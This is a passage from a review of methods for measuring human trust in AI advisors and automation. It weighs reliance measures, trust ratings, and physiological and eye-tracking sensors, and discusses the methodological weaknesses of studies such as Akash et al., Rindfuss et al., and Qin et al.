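The number r sets how much the latest result counts. With r = 0.3, two right answers bring the score to 0.30 and then 0.51, and a mistake on the third problem drops it to 0.06. In sessions the researchers had not used to develop the methods, this score had a correlation of 0.43 with reported trust, compared with 0.35 for the AI's recent accuracy alone. The best method, a statistical model that predicted how trust would change after each problem, had a correlation of 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter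 of the variation in ratings.

The best attempts to detect moments of especially high or low trust did about as well as a detector that catches half of those moments and gives as many false alarms as correct ones.

The four simple rules used the AI's record, its stated confidence and the participant's own accuracy, but not whether the participant had followed the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason's results therefore don't rule out that reliance would reveal more about trust. However, a researcher who inferred trust from switching could not then use that trust to explain switching, because both measures would come from the same decisions.

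A more recent experiment found a large difference in reported trust but no clear difference in behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, analysed data from 572 people, some of whom acted as advisors. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, they talked to an AI chatbot, another participant or nobody. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisors (d = 0.92). But the amounts they gave did not clearly differ, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

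When advisors suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' £35.90. Someone who followed either kind of advisor completely would have given nearly the same sum, so the size of the donation can't show whose advice people relied on more. This makes the result weaker evidence than it looks that trust ratings don't predict what people do with real money. A better test would be how far each person moved towards the amount their advisor suggested. Maier and colleagues could calculate this for some conversations, because people who received advice stated a preference beforehand. People without an advisor did not, so any difference between them and the other groups could also come from stating a first preference.

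### When reliance is the outcome that matters

Reliance is a poor guide to trust, but for many calibration studies this may not matter. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, argue that the aim of research on people and automation is appropriate reliance, not trust itself. A hospital deciding whether to introduce a diagnostic AI needs to know how many of the AI's wrong diagnoses its doctors will accept. If they accept 30%, patients face the same risk whether the doctors trust the AI or are too busy to check it.

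A hospital can measure doctors' reliance on an AI without asking them about trust. If it knows the correct diagnoses, it can also skip asking doctors for a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and count how often their final diagnosis matches an incorrect one from the AI. It should test the AI in the workflow its doctors will use, as Spillner and colleagues recommend. If doctors will see the AI's suggestion straight away, a study that makes them answer first could give the wrong figure.

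Ventura and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that trust ratings add much. They showed 15 AI assessments of skin lesions to 418 people in the UK, and asked them to rate how much they trusted each one, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. People barely distinguished between the three. If laypeople's trust ratings are mostly guesses about accuracy, researchers could ask about accuracy directly and check the answers against the AI's real record, though that question might also change people's behaviour.

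Trust still matters when people can choose whether to use a system. Doctors in a study may follow an AI's advice because the researchers put it on their screens. A doctor who follows it reluctantly may stop opening the program once the study ends, and researchers could not predict this from her reliance during the study.

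## Physiological and eye-tracking measures

People's behaviour is a poor guide to their trust, so some researchers look for signs of trust in the body instead. Stites, Matzen and colleagues argue in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) that ratings interrupt people and make them aware of their own trust, whereas electrodes can record brain activity without intruding. In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Shamszare and Choudhury predicted trust from facial images and skin conductance, and they describe such signals as potential "real-time, objective markers of user trust".

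If physiological sensors can measure trust, researchers could compare the trust of people who rate an AI with the trust of people who never do. But sensors only record sweat, heartbeats or voltages, and researchers usually work out which patterns indicate trust by asking people how much they trust the system.

### What the sensors pick up

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews the main physiological and eye-tracking signals. Each is indirectly related to trust, through something like stress or attention.

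Electrodes on the fingers measure skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Someone working with a machine she distrusts may be tense, and so sweat more. But people also sweat more when they are pleasantly excited or working hard.

The reasoning for heart rate is similar. Stress makes the heart beat faster and more evenly, so a passenger who trusts a self-driving car should show a smaller rise in heart rate during a simulated crash. Kohn and colleagues found mixed evidence for this measure. Stites and colleagues describe a later experiment with a self-driving golf cart, in which heart rate, behaviour and reported trust mostly did not match.

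Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity millisecond by millisecond through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers look either at the response to an event, such as a machine's mistake, or at the strength of rhythms such as theta waves, which repeat four to eight times a second. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp to measure oxygen in the blood, which rises in active parts of the brain. The blood takes several seconds to respond, so fNIRS is less suited to separating events in quick succession.

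Eye tracking has the simplest rationale: people who trust a system spend less time watching it. Eye tracking is a finer-grained version of counting how often people check the system's work.

### An early trust sensor

Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, built what they describe as the first trust sensor based on real-time body signals. They analysed EEG and skin conductance from 45 people who imagined driving a car with an obstacle detector. On each trial, the detector reported an obstacle or a clear road. Participants pressed "trust" or "distrust" and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The detector was always right in one run of trials and right half the time in another.

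Akash and colleagues cut the recordings into one-second windows and trained a separate classifier for each person to tell the two runs apart. On average, the classifiers got 71% of the windows right when they used the same 12 measurements for everybody, and 79% when the researchers chose the measurements for each person. Always guessing "distrust" would have scored roughly 55% to 60%, because somewhat more than half of the windows came from the unreliable run.

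These accuracies are probably too high. Each window overlapped the next by half a second, and the researchers randomly assigned windows to training and testing, so a test window usually shared part of its recording with the training data. They also chose which measurements to use for each person from the same data they later used to score the classifier.

A classifier could also distinguish the runs without detecting trust, because each person did one run after the other and people's signals drift during a session as they relax, tire or get bored. Half of the participants had the runs in the opposite order, but this does not help when each classifier learns from only one person's data.

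The experiment also asked participants about trust. They pressed "trust" or "distrust" 100 times, and the analysed recordings were made while they decided which button to press.

### How a sensor inherits the faults of its label

To train a classifier, researchers must label each stretch of recording with the person's level of trust at the time. Akash and colleagues labelled everything from the reliable run as trust and everything from the unreliable run as distrust. They justified this with a separate online study, in which most people responded as expected.

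This label does not depend on ratings, but it is correct only if a participant's trust matches the machine's performance. If a participant keeps trusting the faulty detector, her recordings are still labelled as distrust. A classifier trained this way is therefore unsuitable for studying trust calibration, because recordings from people with badly calibrated trust are mislabelled. It may also detect anything else that differs between the runs, such as annoyance at being wrong.

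Most other studies use ratings as labels. Suppose people's first ratings run half a point too high, as in the earlier example of initial elevation. People may also be tense at the start of a session because the room and equipment are new, which raises their skin conductance. A model trained on these data will learn that high skin conductance goes with an extra half point of trust.

Now suppose a researcher uses the model with a participant who never rates the AI. As the participant settles in, her skin conductance falls, and the model's estimate of her trust drops by half a point, although her trust has not changed. This error came from asking other people to rate the AI.

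If the questions instead changed the training group's trust itself, their ratings could be honest, and the model might correctly learn how people's bodies respond when they are wary. The model might still work for people who are never asked about their trust, but researchers would have no ratings from those people to check its predictions against.

Turning ratings into categories can add another error. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people read answers to health questions while sensors recorded their gaze, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature. For one prediction task, the study split their questionnaire scores at the median into high and low trust. If the median were 3.8 out of 5, a score of 3.7 would count as low trust and 3.9 as high. About half of the scores would count as low even if people trusted nearly everything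 they read.

The questionnaire also appeared on the same screen as the health information, so some of the eye movements may come from people searching the text for help answering questions such as whether it was impartial.

### Hundreds of ratings to replace a rating

Two recent studies used stronger methods than Akash and colleagues, but they needed many ratings. In both, participants helped a simulated AI look for troop movements in satellite data. The teams share several members, so the studies are not fully independent.

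*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) recorded EEG, fNIRS, skin conductance, heart activity, breathing and gaze in 12 people. Each person worked with four versions of the AI on four different days. The task paused every 45 seconds for a trust rating, which produced 192 ratings per person. Participants also completed the 12-item scale by Jian and colleagues after each of their 24 trials, which added 288 answers per person.

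The researchers held back whole trials for testing and did not use those trials to choose the model's measurements, which avoids two of the problems in the 2018 study. The model accounted for 64% of the variation in ratings on the held-back trials. Its typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.21 for always guessing the overall average.

However, the sensors account for only part of the model's performance. The model also had access to personality questionnaires, button presses and people's answers about how much they had relied on the AI. Some participants consistently gave high ratings and others low ones, so the model could do fairly well by learning each person's usual level from their other trials.

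The model could also use the session, trial and 45-second period numbers. Rindfuss and colleagues included these numbers to account for changes such as boredom and learning. But if first ratings are too high, the numbers would help the model reproduce that error.

Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) estimated trust from EEG alone in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*. Ten people rated their trust every 30 seconds over about three hours of work, or roughly 350 times each. The researchers compared the model's estimates with each person's ratings separately, so the model could not score well just by identifying who tended to trust the AI. The average correlation was 0.60, which accounts for about 36% of the variation in ratings.

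A simpler model that used only the EEG just before each rating reached 0.36. The best model did better partly because it tracked how the signals changed over a trial. For the reported results, it also used EEG recorded after each rating, which would not be available in real time.

Even the correlation of 0.60 may not come entirely from changes in trust. Participants worked with each version of the AI on a different day, and the position of an EEG cap varies slightly each time it is put on. A model trained on some trials from each day might identify the day from the recording and predict that day's average rating.

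Srinivasan and Thomason's best method reached 0.51 without any sensors. The tasks were too different to compare the results directly, but a sensor study should show how much its signals add to a simple record of the AI's successes and failures.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their slider is not an objective measure of trust. They suggest combining it with behavioural measures and questionnaires in future work, which would help show whether the model has learned about trust or only about how people use a slider.

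### Effort, surprise and uncertainty

*Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of research on self-driving cars, treats construct validity as the most important requirement for any trust measure, meaning that the measure should reflect trust and not something else. This is hard to achieve with body signals because events that change trust usually change other things too. When an AI makes a bad mistake, a doctor may trust it less, but she will also be surprised and have more work to do.

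Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) separated trust from some of these other reactions in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*. Thirty participants used three music recommenders, which predicted whether they would like the next song and were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. After every tenth song, participants rated how much they trusted the recommender they were using. They trusted the 80% system most and the 20% system least.

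Theta activity at the front of the head was lowest for the 80% system. It was slightly higher for the 50% system than for the 20% one, but that difference was well within chance. A researcher using theta activity to measure trust would have missed the clear difference in people's ratings of the two worse systems.

This may be because theta activity reflects uncertainty. People can use a system that is wrong 80% of the time by expecting the opposite of what it predicts, and a model of participants' song ratings suggests that they learned to do this. The 50% system gave them no information. Pupil size while people looked at the prediction did not differ detectably between the three systems.

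Stites and colleagues studied how the brain responds to an AI's individual mistakes. Twenty-four people watched a simulated AI identify letters with either 60% or 90% accuracy, and rated their trust after each block. One brain response to the AI's mistakes was larger when the AI was 90% accurate. Stites and colleagues interpret this as a reaction to a rare and surprising event, and note that no known brain response is specific to trust in automation.

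Stites and colleagues also tested whether people with larger responses reported more trust. De Visser and colleagues had earlier found this correlation for a different brain response, but Stites and colleagues did not replicate it. Only one of their 12 correlations was significant, and there people with smaller responses reported more trust. Researchers cannot use the size of a response to tell how much someone trusts an AI if studies disagree on whether larger or smaller responses go with more trust.

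Combining sensors does not necessarily make trust measurement much more accurate. In *PPTP* (2025), a study of 30 people working with a robot, skin conductance alone identified which of three levels of trust a person had with 77.3% accuracy, and heart signals alone with 77.1%. Using all the body signals together raised accuracy only to 78.5%, perhaps because they largely reflect the same general state, such as tension or effort. Adding task performance data raised it to 81.1%.

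### Watching the system

Gaze is more directly connected to trust, especially in driving. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (2016), Hergeth and colleagues had 35 people do a visually demanding task while riding in a simulated self-driving car. People who reported more trust in the car monitored it less often, and those whose trust rose more during the session tended to reduce their monitoring more.

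Later work supports this finding. *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, another driving study, found that people with higher trust watched the road less, paid more attention to a second task and had lower skin conductance. Stites and colleagues describe a study of automated parking in which people spent longer watching a system they reported trusting less.

Drivers who look at the road less do not always trust the car more, though. A driver might glance at the road ten times a minute while listening to music and six times while typing a message, yet trust the car equally in both cases. Hergeth and colleagues gave everyone the same kind of distraction, so differences between tasks cannot easily explain their result, but they would mislead a researcher who compared drivers doing different things.

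The meaning of a glance also depends on what people are looking at. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* cites research that associates longer and more frequent looks at a piece of information with greater trust in it. In a car, though, watching the automation is a sign of distrust. Someone reading an AI's explanation for a diagnosis could be engaged by it or looking for a mistake, and reading time would not show which.

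Kohn and colleagues recommend measuring trust by gaze when a system occupies a distinct area, such as one panel of a control room. Many AI advisors give only a short text answer, so users have little to monitor. Users may also check the answer elsewhere, as Yazan and colleagues' participants did when they opened other web pages.

The evidence that gaze reflects trust also comes from people who rated their trust, so gaze might reflect trust less accurately in drivers who were never asked to rate it.

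### New people and new places

A sensor can measure people's trust without asking them about it only if its model works on people who gave no ratings for training. Many published accuracy figures come from an easier test, in which the model was trained on other recordings of the same person.

Akash and colleagues tested their 12 shared measurements on 12 people whose data they had not used to select the measurements, and average accuracy was still 73%. This suggests that the same measurements can be useful for different people, but the researchers trained a separate classifier for each person, so they did not test whether an already trained classifier works on someone new.

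When measurements were chosen separately for each person, only 11 of the 149 candidates were useful for at least four of the 45 participants. Accuracy ranged from 62% for one person to 100% for another. *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020) also warns that the ten measurements in an earlier version of this sensor probably do not suit everyone.

The problem remained in newer work by Rindfuss and colleagues, who report that their model's predictions got worse when they left a person out of the training data entirely. They do not say by how much. Even for people in the training data, the typical error ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. It was largest for a participant whose trust changed sharply, and sharp changes are the ones researchers most want to follow.

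Neither of the satellite studies tested whether a trained model would work on a different task. A model trained to detect distrust in people studying satellite images may not detect it in a doctor talking to a patient.

Wearing sensors may change how people behave. At the start of each session run by Rindfuss and colleagues, two staff members fitted the participant with a cap, a chest band, electrodes and eye-tracking glasses. Participants then heard a reminder of the definition of trust and how the researchers would measure it. This preparation might make people more careful with the AI, or uncomfortable enough to want to finish quickly. To find out, researchers would need to compare these participants with people who do the same task without equipment.

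Rindfuss and colleagues accept that nobody could realistically wear all six kinds of sensor at work, and hope that one or two will eventually be enough. Even a single sensor can restrict people. Akash and colleagues, for instance, told participants to keep their hands steady on the desk so that movement would not disturb the recordings.

### How the signals compare

The table judges each signal as a measure of trust in an AI advisor.

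| Signal | Avoids asking? | Specific to trust? | Works outside the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Not during training, and the best models need many ratings from each user | No, it also changes with surprise and probably uncertainty | Not yet shown, and the cap is awkward to wear |
| fNIRS | Not during training | Unclear, because the recent work combines it with other signals | Not yet shown, and it also needs a cap |
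| Skin conductance | Not during training | No, it rises with stress, excitement and effort | Easier to wear, but sensitive to movement |
| Heart rate | Not during training | No, and evidence of any link to trust is mixed | Easy to wear, but hard to interpret |
| Gaze | Yes, if researchers simply count glances | Partly, when the system has its own place to look | The most promising, especially in vehicles |

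Although gaze is an imperfect measure of trust, it could also help researchers find out whether trust questions change people. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of drivers to rate their trust, and track everyone's eyes. If the drivers who gave ratings watched the road more, the questions would have changed how they monitored the car. This change might appear before any difference in how often they took control. The comparison needs no trained model and no ratings from the other half.

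However, detecting an effect as small as those found in other fields would take several hundred drivers, and Hergeth and colleagues tested only 35.
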